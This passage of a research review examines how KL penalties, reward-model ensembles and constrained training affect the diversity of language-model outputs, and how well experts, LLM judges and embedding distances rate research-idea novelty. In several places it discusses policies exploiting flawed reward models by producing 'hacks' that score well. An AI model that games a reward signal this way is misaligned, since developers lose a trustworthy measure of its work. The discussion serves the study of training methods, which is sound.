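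GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to generate 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favored. The shape of the target can't fully explain this, because with equal rewards the target keeps the base model's mix of 1s and 2s, so any run that settled on 2 moved away from it.

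d'Aliberti and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could account for such runs. An answer with a small lead appears in more of the training samples, so training reinforces it more, and its lead grows. An answer that stops appearing gets no reinforcement at all. They tested models on problems with many valid solutions, such as coloring a graph, where a program can check both whether an answer is right and which solution it uses. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers were less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training methods and five kinds of problem. On the Python tasks, it went from solving 73 of 128 problems in more than one way to as few as 22.

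Collapse can also occur without a KL penalty. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies it with β set to zero throughout, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward, which creates a pressure that a KL penalty only opposes. The right baseline for measuring a defense's effect on diversity is therefore an undefended policy that went through the same training. Comparing the defended policy with the reference model instead would attribute to the defense a loss of diversity that reward training would have caused anyway.

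### What happened when researchers varied the penalty

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct experiment in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's choices between outputs. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then used the result both as the reference model and as the starting point for training against a reward model. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries and measured how much these differed in wording, in meaning (using sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as points in space) and in logic (whether sentences contradicted or implied one another).

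With Kirk and colleagues' usual penalty of 0.05, the policy's summaries were much less varied than the reference model's in wording and meaning, and about equally varied in logic. This comparison between a policy and its reference model shows the combined effect of reward training and the penalty. To isolate the penalty's effect, they also trained policies with penalties (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Stronger penalties made the summaries for a given post less varied, and generally worse according to GPT-4, which compared them with the reference summaries.

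This is the opposite of the optimistic prediction, and it is hard to reconcile with the formula for the ideal policy. As β grows without limit, the ideal policy becomes the reference model, which was more varied than the policy at 0.05. For the formula to hold, diversity would have to fall as the penalty rises and then recover somewhere above 1.0. That could happen if fairly strong penalties steered the model toward one familiar and decent kind of summary. Or training with a large penalty may never have come close to the ideal policy, in which case the result reflects the training algorithm more than KL penalties. The sweep cannot distinguish these explanations, so it is weak evidence that penalties reduce diversity in general, though it is better evidence that developers can't rely on a stronger penalty to restore diversity.

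Best-of-n sampling did better in the same study. Choosing the best of 16 summaries gave higher quality than reinforcement learning, and across different posts the chosen summaries were about as varied in wording and meaning as the reference model's, or more varied. But a developer has to generate 16 summaries for every one delivered.

The type of KL divergence may matter as well as the strength of the penalty. The usual "reverse" KL averages over the policy's outputs. "Forward" KL averages over the reference model's outputs, so it heavily penalizes a policy that rarely produces outputs common in the reference model. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), pass@k fell in models trained with a reverse KL penalty and in models trained with no penalty. Models trained with reverse KL produced a single style of solution, while those trained with forward KL produced several. GX-Chen and colleagues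 dispute that this result generalizes. They show that maximizing reward with a forward KL penalty has a different target distribution than people usually assume, and that this distribution can also have a single peak. In their experiments, neither kind of KL preserved diversity without a further change to the reward.

### Separating spread from closeness to the reference model

A KL penalty can be split into two parts:

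−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more outputs. The other term is larger when the policy's outputs are likely under the reference model. An ordinary penalty gives both terms the same weight, so a developer who uses it to encourage more entropy also has to push the policy harder toward outputs that are likely under the reference model.

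Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, gave the parts separate weights, α for entropy and β for closeness to the reference model. The ideal policy becomes

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(R(y)/α)

Slocum and colleagues were responding to the way ordinary training exaggerates majority preferences. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer, 20% prefer another, and the reference model writes both equally often. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the four-to-one preference to the tenth power, and the ideal policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which is slightly odd because an even weaker penalty would make the exaggeration worse. Raising β to 1 would restore the 80/20 split, but it would also pull the policy much harder toward the reference model. It would be more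 precise to object that β controls both how much the policy exaggerates preferences and how close it stays to the reference model.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode-anchored reward augmentation, changes the rewards instead. It picks an output that is common under the reference model and scores above a quality threshold. Every other output above the threshold gets that output's reward plus a bonus for being rarer under the reference model. The bonus is just large enough to make all the outputs above the threshold equally likely.

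The earlier three-idea example shows how the two methods would work in ideation. The hack and the good unusual idea have the same high proxy reward, but the reference model writes the hack nine times as often.

| Training target | Conventional | Hack | Good unusual | Mean gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 14.2% | 77.3% | 8.6% | 0.40 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 54.9% | 40.6% | 4.5% | 0.68 |
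| Separate weights, α = 1, β = 0.5 | 24.3% | 56.8% | 18.9% | 0.81 |
| Mode anchoring, β = 0.5 | 8.4% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 1.46 |

Doubling the ordinary penalty from 0.5 to 1 roughly halves the good unusual idea's share, while doubling only the entropy weight more than doubles that share. The share rises in the second case because β/α is now one half, so the formula takes the square root of each reference probability and the nine-to-one ratio between the hack and the good idea shrinks to three to one. Mode anchoring removes the ratio.

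The example makes both methods look too good because it contains only three ideas. Suppose the reference model could also write 1,000 pieces of nonsense, each with a probability of one in a million and a reward of 0. Together, they would make up about 0.002% of the policy's outputs under the ordinary penalty at β = 0.5, but about 9% with the separate weights, because extra entropy makes every rare output more likely and most rare outputs are bad. Mode anchoring avoids this because nonsense falls below the quality threshold, but it would also make any rare hack that the reward model scores above the threshold more likely. With 20 more such hacks, each would become as common as the good idea, whose share would fall below 5%. Both methods still depend on a reward model that scores good unusual outputs higher than bad ones.

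Slocum and colleagues tested their method on Mistral-7B, which they trained on people's choices between chat responses. The ordinarily trained model kept using the same doctor's name and family relationship when they asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. Raising its sampling temperature, which makes each word choice more random, increased variety but also produced many non-words. Setting α to twice β increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage, though quality still declined when they raised α further. They suggest that some disagreement between raters is noise, and that exaggerating the majority view partly corrects for it.

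The gains from mode anchoring were less clear outside the simple number task. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, which makes this experiment more relevant to ideation than those with exact checkers. Two standard training methods raised the diversity of word sequences from 0.41 to about 0.50 but lowered semantic diversity from 0.22 to 0.19, so whether diversity rose or fell depends on the metric. Standard training produced about 3.9 distinct kinds of answer. Mode anchoring produced 4.6 with forward KL and 4.1 with reverse KL, but the reverse KL improvement was within the margin of error.

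### Relaxing the penalty where the model is uncertain

A developer can also vary the penalty within a single output. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a small GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out its steps, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to handle the extra digit but its earlier training led it to treat the number as shorter. The model's predictions were noticeably less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, and a mistake there nearly always made the answer wrong.

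Vassoyan and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty at each token by a measure of the original model's certainty, raised to an adjustable power. This kept the policy close to the original model where that model was confident and let it move more freely elsewhere. The resulting model learned eight-digit addition much better than one trained with an ordinary KL penalty. With the ordinary penalty, the probability of getting the critical tokens right repeatedly fell back toward its starting level.

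The slipping back directly shows a penalty suppressing correct but initially unlikely outputs, so it bears on the pessimistic prediction. But the experiment measured accuracy, and each addition problem has only one right answer, so it provides no evidence about diversity. The method also helps only where the reference model is uncertain. If the reference model gives a stock research method a probability of 99.9% at the point where a proposal names its method, the penalty stays near full strength there, and an unusual research method gets almost no help.

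### Ensembles and constraints

Coste and colleagues report that an ensemble of reward models combined with a small KL penalty prevents overoptimization "at no performance cost". They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against five reward models, used a larger model as the gold judge, and in some experiments mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With these noisy labels, a policy trained on a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop overoptimizing, which considerably reduced its gold reward. With an ensemble that used the lowest score or subtracted the variance from the mean, a penalty of 0.01 was enough.

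Performance in that claim means gold reward. Coste and colleagues also report win rates and sample outputs, but their main results include no measure of diversity. A policy that always gave the same excellent response to a given prompt would show no loss in gold reward.

Unusual ideas could become more or less common. With a penalty 20 times smaller, an unusual idea needs only a twentieth of the reward advantage to overcome its rarity. But the ensemble may already have removed that advantage if its members score the idea differently. A smaller penalty also magnifies small differences in reward, which could leave the policy with one dominant answer per prompt. An ensemble might therefore increase novelty and reduce diversity at once. An experimenter could measure diversity by drawing 16 responses per prompt from each policy, as Kirk and colleagues did, and comparing policies that have the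 same gold reward.

Constrained training limits how far the policy can push a reward. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that combine several models, each scoring a different aspect of quality. Each model is a useful guide only up to some score, and that point depends on how the models correlate with one another. The method adjusts the models' weights during training to keep each score within its useful range. This improved evaluation performance. Such a cap might also preserve more variety than a strong KL penalty does, because it removes the incentive to keep raising scores without holding the policy to familiar outputs, but the evaluation again measures quality and so cannot confirm this.

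*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) makes diversity the goal and quality the constraint, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The policy varies its outputs as much as it can while meeting a quality standard. One version keeps a KL limit and another drops it. Dropping it would be risky for an idea generator when the quality score comes from a flawed reward model, because training would encourage the policy to produce a wide range of hacks that meet the standard.

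### How far do these results carry over to research ideas?

Reward training probably narrows a model's outputs in research too, since it does so in summarization with a learned reward model and in problems with exact checkers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that as a model concentrated its answers on questions it had already solved, its answers to unsolved questions also became less varied than the base model's. Research questions are unsolved, so training on familiar problems could narrow the ideas a model offers for new ones. However, the study counted different final answers to questions with known solutions, and research ideas have no such answer to count.

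The numerical settings do not carry over. A penalty of β = 0.05 has a different effect when rewards run from 0 to 1 than when they run from 1 to 5, because the ideal policy depends on reward divided by β. The equal-rewards argument applies directly to a generator with an all-or-nothing reward, as in *Debate as Reward*, but less directly to one trained on predicted ratings. Two good ideas seldom get the same predicted rating, so the strength of the penalty determines which one the generator produces more often.

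When a program can verify every answer, there is also little risk of reward hacking, so a developer can drop the KL penalty and seek diversity in other ways. A developer who relies on a learned judge of research ideas can't drop the penalty as safely, because some of the unusual outputs that a weaker penalty allows will be hacks. Experiments on verifiable tasks can therefore show how much variety a penalty removes, but not how much of that variety was worth keeping.

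The length of research proposals also makes their diversity hard to measure. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity among the instruction-following models they compared. They suspected that their metrics suited short outputs better, and noted that RLHF models wrote longer responses, which can distort the scores. Research proposals are longer still, and two proposals can describe the same method in almost entirely different words.

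The optimistic prediction also depends on the reference model being varied, and today's strongest models may not be. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-coloring problems and sampled eight answers to each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colorings on average. On some problem types, even 512 samples missed most of the known solutions. A KL penalty toward a model like this would preserve very little variety.

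Chemistry is probably a closer match to research than chat or arithmetic, since chemical language models propose new molecules and chemists want many that are both good and different. GX-Chen and colleagues used REINVENT, a standard training method for such models, with a reward for binding strength and ease of synthesis. On one task, it found about 6,570 unique molecules that scored at least 0.80, which fell into 67 groups by a measure of broad structural variety. About 1,610 of these molecules scored at least 0.85, but they fell into only 7 groups. Mode anchoring slightly raised the number of unique molecules but not the number of groups.

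That experiment compared reward schemes without varying the penalty. *Augmented Hill-Climb increases reinforcement learning efficiency for language-based de novo molecule generation* varied a comparable setting, σ, which weights the score against the original model's preferences. Its more efficient training method produced more repeated molecules, which a filter against repetition fixed. With the filter in place, changing σ affected how far the new molecules' properties went beyond those in the original model's training data. This comes close to measuring how defense strength affects novelty. Chemists can make this measurement because they can compute a molecule's properties and compare them with those of known molecules, but for a research idea someone first has to decide which properties make it new.

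## Can experts or language models rate the novelty of an idea reliably?

An expert or a language model usually judges the novelty of a research idea by reading a proposal and scoring how new it is. Experts often disagree about a single idea, language models have biases that averaging doesn't remove, and both tend to mix novelty with quality. A defense therefore has to reduce novelty by a fairly large amount before ratings can establish the loss.

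### How raters score novelty

Raters can give each idea a number on an absolute scale. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) used a typical scale from 1 to 10. A 1 means the idea matches many existing papers, a 5 means it differs too little to justify a new paper, a 6 means it is probably original enough for one, and an 8 means it differs in major ways from all known work. A 10 also requires the idea to be impactful, so the top of the scale measures importance as well as novelty.

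Some language models are more reliable at pairwise comparison, where they pick the better of two ideas, than at scoring ideas individually. While building an idea generator for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) found that language models predicted papers' review scores poorly. But given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

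A developer then has to turn these choices into scores. In *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this by comparing an idea with published papers and adapting the Elo system from chess. If the idea's current score is s_A and the paper's is s_B, the idea's expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/d))

The idea's score then changes by K · (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. K sets the size of each step, and the constant d sets how much a gap in scores matters. Beating a much stronger paper therefore raises the score more than beating a weak one. LigBench uses this method for overall quality, contribution and soundness, but not for novelty, which depends on the whole literature rather than on one opponent. Its novelty score is 70% a similarity calculation and 30% a language model's estimate.

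In a blind review, raters aren't told who or what produced an idea. The writing style can still reveal the source, so Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts then did no better than chance at identifying which ideas came from a model.

Some language-model judges search the literature before they score an idea. The search doesn't help if it misses the relevant paper, or if finding the paper doesn't change the score. Xin and colleagues saw both failures when they tested judges on 50 published ideas. Of two judges with web search, InnoEval found the source paper for only 14% of the ideas and ARIS for 48%. Intern-Atlas, which searches a graph of linked papers, found it for 80% but still rated all 50 ideas as novel.

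### Ratings before and after researchers carried out the ideas

The best-known human study of novelty is by Si and colleagues in 2024. They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each about prompting language models, and had a generator based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 49 ideas on the same topics. A third group contained 49 ideas that one author picked by hand from the generator's output. In total, 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, two to four per idea.

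The generator's ideas had an average novelty score of 5.64, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas and 5.81 for the hand-picked group. The generator's lead of 0.80 over the researchers' ideas was statistically significant, and it remained so when Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each idea first (0.76) and when they compared only scores from the same reviewer (0.94). The generator's proposals also averaged 1,186 words, compared with 902 for the researchers', and the extra length may have helped them.

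For the 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study. Each spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

| Source of ideas | Ideas | Novelty on paper | Novelty after execution | Change |
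|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 24 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Researchers | 19 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |

The model's ideas lost their 0.87 lead, and the researchers' ideas ended up 0.17 ahead. That final gap could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' changes was significant.

Since the methods stayed the same, so did their distance from earlier work, and at least one of the two sets of ratings must have measured something besides novelty. The first reviewers may have given credit for ambitious plans. For example, one of the model's ideas got high excitement scores partly because it proposed a study with native speakers, which the researcher who carried it out replaced with automatic scoring. Or the later reviewers may have lowered their novelty scores because the results were disappointing, as ratings of how well the model's ideas worked fell by 1.88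 points. Disappointment could plausibly have affected the novelty scores, because novelty and overall scores were correlated at 0.73 in the first study (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But the researchers' ideas also lost 0.63 points in overall score with no drop in novelty, so disappointment alone may not explain the pattern.

Novelty ratings of the written ideas also did not predict which ideas would be rated novel after someone carried them out. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.02 for the model's ideas and −0.08 for the researchers'. With so few ideas, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4. The study covers only ideas about prompting, written by researchers and a 2024 model, so a current model's ideas might lose more or less novelty when carried out.

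### How closely do experts agree?

*Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) measured how often two reviewers gave the same novelty score to an idea, using the 98 ideas from the generator and the researchers in the first study. The two scores matched exactly 19.6% of the time and were within one point 49.1% of the time. Two scores drawn at random from a bell curve with the same spread would match about 16% of the time and be within one point about 44% of the time. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that at least two thirds of the variation in scores within each group came from reviewers disagreeing about the same idea.

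Si and colleagues measured agreement by splitting the reviewers into two halves, using one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checking the result against the other half. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test on full papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, gave 71.9%. Experts probably agree less about ideas than about papers because ideas have no results to look at.

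Later studies also found moderate agreement. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected over 6,000 pairwise votes from experts. When more than one expert rated a pair, they agreed about overall quality 56.8% of the time, counting ties as half votes. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.60 on all five dimensions. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas on six dimensions, including novelty, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57.

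Raters who agree only moderately on single ideas can still produce a stable ranking of the systems that generated them. When *Ideation Arena* repeatedly dropped a random half of its raters, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from all of them. But as with an ensemble of reward models, averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, and a ranking distorted by such a bias would be just as stable.

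### What do conference novelty scores measure?

Researchers who want thousands of human ratings often turn to peer review. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to score each paper's "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance". Liu and Zhai (2026) tested whether these scores are a good standard for judging automatic measures of novelty in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*. For each kind of novelty, they took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers agreed closely.

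RAG-Novelty, in which a language model reads a paper's title and abstract along with summaries of related papers, had a correlation of 0.69 with technical novelty and 0.58 with empirical novelty. No other system had a positive correlation above 0.18. But when Liu and Zhai replaced the related papers with those of a randomly chosen paper, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.58. The system was therefore hardly using the related papers, and in a later test it also failed to detect an exact copy of the paper among them. Its success must have come mainly from the language model's reading of the title and abstract.

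Liu and Zhai suspected that it was detecting quality. Whether ICLR had accepted a paper correctly predicted its technical novelty group (high or low) 93.5% of the time and its empirical novelty group 97% of the time. Among accepted papers alone, every system's correlation fell to 0.15 or less in absolute value and was no longer significant.

The disappearance of the correlations is weaker evidence than it seems. The published percentages imply that 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the high-novelty group. Looking only at accepted papers therefore removed almost all the low-novelty ones, leaving little variation for even a perfect measure of novelty to detect. The test does establish that novelty and quality are too closely linked in these scores to separate. If a defense improves quality while reducing novelty, a judge trained to reproduce these scores could give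 higher novelty scores.

### Do language-model judges agree with experts?

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested language model judges on research questions, which are simpler to assess than full proposals. They used language models to reconstruct 1,434 questions pursued in 746 computer science papers. Six language models then read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated every question from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap in the literature.

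The judges gave the generated questions high scores. When they scored each question alone, both judges rated at least one of GPT-5.5's five questions less obvious than the authors' question in 27% of cases. This rose to 49% when they saw the questions side by side, mainly because there were fewer ties. Two experts then made blind comparisons between the authors' question and the best of GPT-5.5's five for 50 sets of papers.

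| Rater | Found GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Found the authors' question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The figures overstate the judges' preference for generated questions, because GPT-5.5 had five chances to beat a single question. If a judge ranked all six questions at random without ties, one of GPT-5.5's would come first 83% of the time. The experts usually preferred the authors' question to the best of the five, which is harder to attribute to chance.

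The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the papers the model had read. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the judges to rate "source-boundedness" from 0 to 3, where a high score means a question stays close to a single paper, dataset or metric. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, while even the least source-bound of GPT-5.5's five averaged 1.17. The judges evidently recognized narrowness when asked about it but didn't treat it as a lack of novelty.

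Generated questions are narrower as a group, but narrowness does little to predict which question an expert will prefer in a particular pair, although Sinhahajari and colleagues argue that it strongly correlates with the experts' judgments. Expert 1's choice of the less obvious question matched the two judges' choices of the less source-bound one in 72% and 76% of pairs. But all three usually chose the authors' question, so their choices would match in about 65% and 71% of pairs by chance. Expert 2's choices matched the judges' in only 46% and 50% of pairs, slightly less than expected by chance.

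When the prompt had fewer restrictions, Gemini's questions became as broad as the authors', and their source-boundedness fell from 1.00 to 0.47. Their average originality, as judged by Gemini itself, also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90. The experts still preferred the authors' questions, in 62% and 56% of pairs, and showed no clear sign of seeing a similar drop in novelty, though they had judged a different model's questions in the first round. A defense that made ideas broader could therefore appear to reduce novelty under this judge even if experts saw no loss.

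Larger tests have found other biases. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared language-model judges' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings. The judges' scores bunched in the upper middle of the scale, while the experts often used the extremes. Bunched scores make ideas look more alike than they are, so a judge may understate how much a defense reduces novelty. The judges also rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones.

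*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) asked language models to reproduce novelty labels on a five-point scale. The best model scored 17.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight. Random guessing would score 20 if all five labels were equally common, and less if they were not. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) repeated the test on 1,381 ideas with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best score was 17.1. The average error was about one point, roughly the same as if a judge always answered 3. The labels may partly explain these poor results, because they come from the same ICLR scores that Liu and Zhai found hard to separate from quality.

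The best evidence for language-model judges comes from *InsightPro*, where GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts, slightly above the experts' 0.57 with one another. Weaker judges had lower correlations, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. But Astra had generated all the ideas in the sample. Overrating them all by a constant amount wouldn't change the correlation, so this test can't show whether Astra favors its own ideas, which is the bias that matters most when comparing two different models.

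An automatic judge can also agree with experts more closely than they agree with one another, because each expert's rating contains random error. *Navigating Ideation Space* nevertheless treats the agreement between experts as the ceiling for a judge. If two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.57, a judge that perfectly predicted the average of a very large panel would have a correlation of √0.57, or about 0.75, with either of them. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) warns of a related problem in its own test, which compared a judge with the average of several people but compared individual people only with one another. If people's scores have a correlation of 0.41, a figure the paper cites from earlier work, one person's scores would have a correlation of about 0.49 with the average of two others. A judge that scored 0.42 against such an average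 would seem to match the 0.41 between people, but it would be worse than a person measured the same way.

Strong judges don't always prefer machine-written text. Xin and colleagues had experts choose the better idea in 50 pairs, each with one human and one generated idea. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts in 79% of them, while eight general-purpose reward models agreed in only 8% to 41%. In another 50 pairs, where language models had written both ideas, GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts in 82%. This second set is the closest of these tests to comparing two policies, but the experts were choosing the better idea overall, and the models ranged from small to very large, so many of the choices may have been easy. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) points out that large tests of novelty judges have mostly used human-written ideas, so a good result there may not carry over to a policy's output.

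### Separating dissimilarity from surprise

Some of the confusion comes from asking for a single novelty score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used two scales to rate methods for making language models safer. Dissimilarity measures how much a method differs from published work, and surprise measures how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would be to think of it.

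| Score | Dissimilarity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Essentially a published technique | The field's default method, used as it is |
| 21–40 | A close variant, such as a known method with a new dataset | A predictable combination of standard techniques |
| 41–60 | Related to known work, but with a substantial part or combination that no single paper contains | A sensible but not immediately obvious change that shows real insight |
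| 61–80 | Most parts, or the training signal, have no close published counterpart | A part or combination that most researchers would not think to try |
| 81–100 | No close match in the literature | A new training signal that a literature search does not turn up |

The scores for dissimilarity and surprise can differ. A routine combination of two standard methods could be unlike any published work but unsurprising, because researchers may have thought it too dull to try. A small change to a famous method could be surprising despite its similarity to earlier work if it rests on an insight that everyone else missed. A defense might remove one kind of idea and keep the other, and a single score would not show the difference.

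Chen and colleagues told the judges to search the web, name the papers they compared each idea with, and look for earlier work that undercut the idea's novelty before giving a high score. The judges rated only the core training mechanism and ignored its complexity and whether it worked. Rating only the mechanism should keep quality from affecting the score, though a strange and useless method can score highly. It may also catch relabeled ideas like the "consensus-calibrated epistemic aggregation" in the earlier example, since a majority vote under a new name should still score below 20 on both scales.

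Three Claude models each rated every idea twice, and Chen and colleagues averaged the six scores. Averaging reduces random error, but related models may share the same blind spots, and a Claude model had also written many of the ideas. The description of the scales includes no check against human raters. Chen and colleagues also used the surprise scale to filter ideas in a separate experiment, so any flaw in the scale would affect which ideas passed the filter.

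### How large a difference can ratings support?

For expert reviews, we can estimate this from the spread of scores in the 2024 study. With 49 ideas per group and two to four reviews of each, the standard error of the difference between two groups was about 0.27 points. A measured difference has to be about twice that, or roughly half a point on the ten-point scale, to be unlikely to have arisen by chance. Detecting a smaller true difference takes many more ideas. The table gives the number required for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the same spread, number of reviews per idea and payment of $25 per review.

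| True difference (1 to 10 scale) | Ideas per policy | Total reviews | Payments to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 28 | 130 | $3,300 |
| 0.75 | 49 | 230 | $5,700 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 510 | $13,000 |
| 0.25 | 440 | 2,050 | $51,000 |

In the earlier invented table of training runs, the loss of novelty at equal gold reward was 0.2 points on a five-point scale. That is the same share of the range as 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, so detecting it would take about 136 ideas from each policy. A developer could use fewer ideas by giving both policies the same requests and having the same experts rate both sets of answers, which removes differences between topics and between strict and lenient reviewers.

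More reviews would not fix errors that favor one policy. In the execution study, a 0.87-point lead on paper vanished once researchers carried out the ideas. Two versions of the same model probably write more alike than a model and a person do, so the error should be smaller. But nobody has measured it, and a length penalty or a stricter judge can change how a policy writes. For now, a difference of half a point to one point supports the claim that experts find one policy's proposals more novel on paper. A difference well above one point would be better evidence that the ideas themselves are more novel.

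Language-model judges can rate thousands of ideas cheaply, so random error is a smaller problem than bias. In Sinhahajari and colleagues' study, the change of prompt lowered Gemini's originality scores by 0.49 on a three-point range, equivalent to about 1.5 points on the experts' scale, but the experts' preferences showed no clear matching change. Gaps between current models can be much smaller. In Wang and colleagues' *LigBench*, GPT-5.2's ideas averaged 2.58 out of 5 for novelty and GPT-5's averaged 2.53, across 110 ideas each, while accepted and rejected conference papers differed by 0.39. Experts checked the benchmark's other three dimensions on 100 pairs and agreed with the language model's choices 71% to 79% of the time, but they did not check novelty. A gap of 0.05 in these unchecked scores is no basis for calling either model's ideas more novel. Before relying on even a large gap,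 a developer should have experts rate a sample of ideas from both policies and check that the judge's errors are similar for each.

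## Do embedding distances measure novelty?

Computing a novelty score is much cheaper than paying experts to read proposals. The usual method converts each text into numbers with an embedding model and treats an idea's distance from earlier papers as its novelty. These distances reliably identify near-copies, and they can show when a model's ideas are similar to one another. But the distance also grows when an idea is nonsensical or just renames a known method, so a defense that removes nonsense can appear to reduce novelty.

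### From text to distance

An embedding is a list of numbers, often about 1,000 of them, that represents what a text is about. The embedding model learns to give texts on similar subjects lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The similarity is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine distance is d(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b), which is 0.04 here.

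Unrelated texts seldom have a similarity near 0. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured similarity within collections of computer game descriptions, computer science abstracts and patent applications. The median similarity between two texts from the same collection ranged from 0.25 to 0.59, depending on the collection and the embedding model. A similarity of 0.5 can therefore be high for one collection and model but ordinary for another.

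### Measures of novelty and diversity

The simplest novelty measure, which comes from Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding*, is the distance from an idea x to the closest paper p in the reference pool:

nearest distance(x) = min d(x, p)

Raw distances depend on the field, because papers in some fields sit closer together than in others. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, therefore compare an idea's surroundings with those of its neighbors. Their measure, relative neighbor density, starts with the average distance from a text x to its Q nearest papers:

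ND(x) = (1/Q) · Σ d(x, x_k), for k = 1 to Q

It then computes ND for each of the idea's P nearest papers and finds the idea's place among them:

score(x) = 100 · (number of the P papers with ND ≤ ND(x)) / P

With P = 100 and Q = 50, a score of 90 means the idea is at least as isolated as 90 of its 100 nearest papers. To test the measure, Wang, Cui and Jiang checked how often a recent paper from a leading venue scored above an older, highly cited one. When papers were scored by average distance to their five nearest papers, the recent paper scored higher 86% of the time in computer science and 70% in medicine, but only 36% on a mixture of the two fields. With relative neighbor density, the rates were 82%, 77% and 80%.

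The test oddly labels highly cited papers as not novel because so much similar work now surrounds them, so a paper that founded a field counts as unoriginal. The advantage on mixed fields also matters less for measuring how much a defense reduces novelty, since a developer can give both policies the same requests.

The local outlier factor is a similar comparison from the study of anomalies. If d_k(o) is the distance from paper o to its own k-th nearest neighbor, the local density around x is

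density(x) = 1 / mean of max{d(x, o), d_k(o)}

where the mean covers the k papers o nearest to x. The local outlier factor is the mean density of those k papers divided by density(x). A value of 1 means that x is in as crowded a spot as its neighbors, and a value of 2 means that its neighbors' surroundings are twice as dense.

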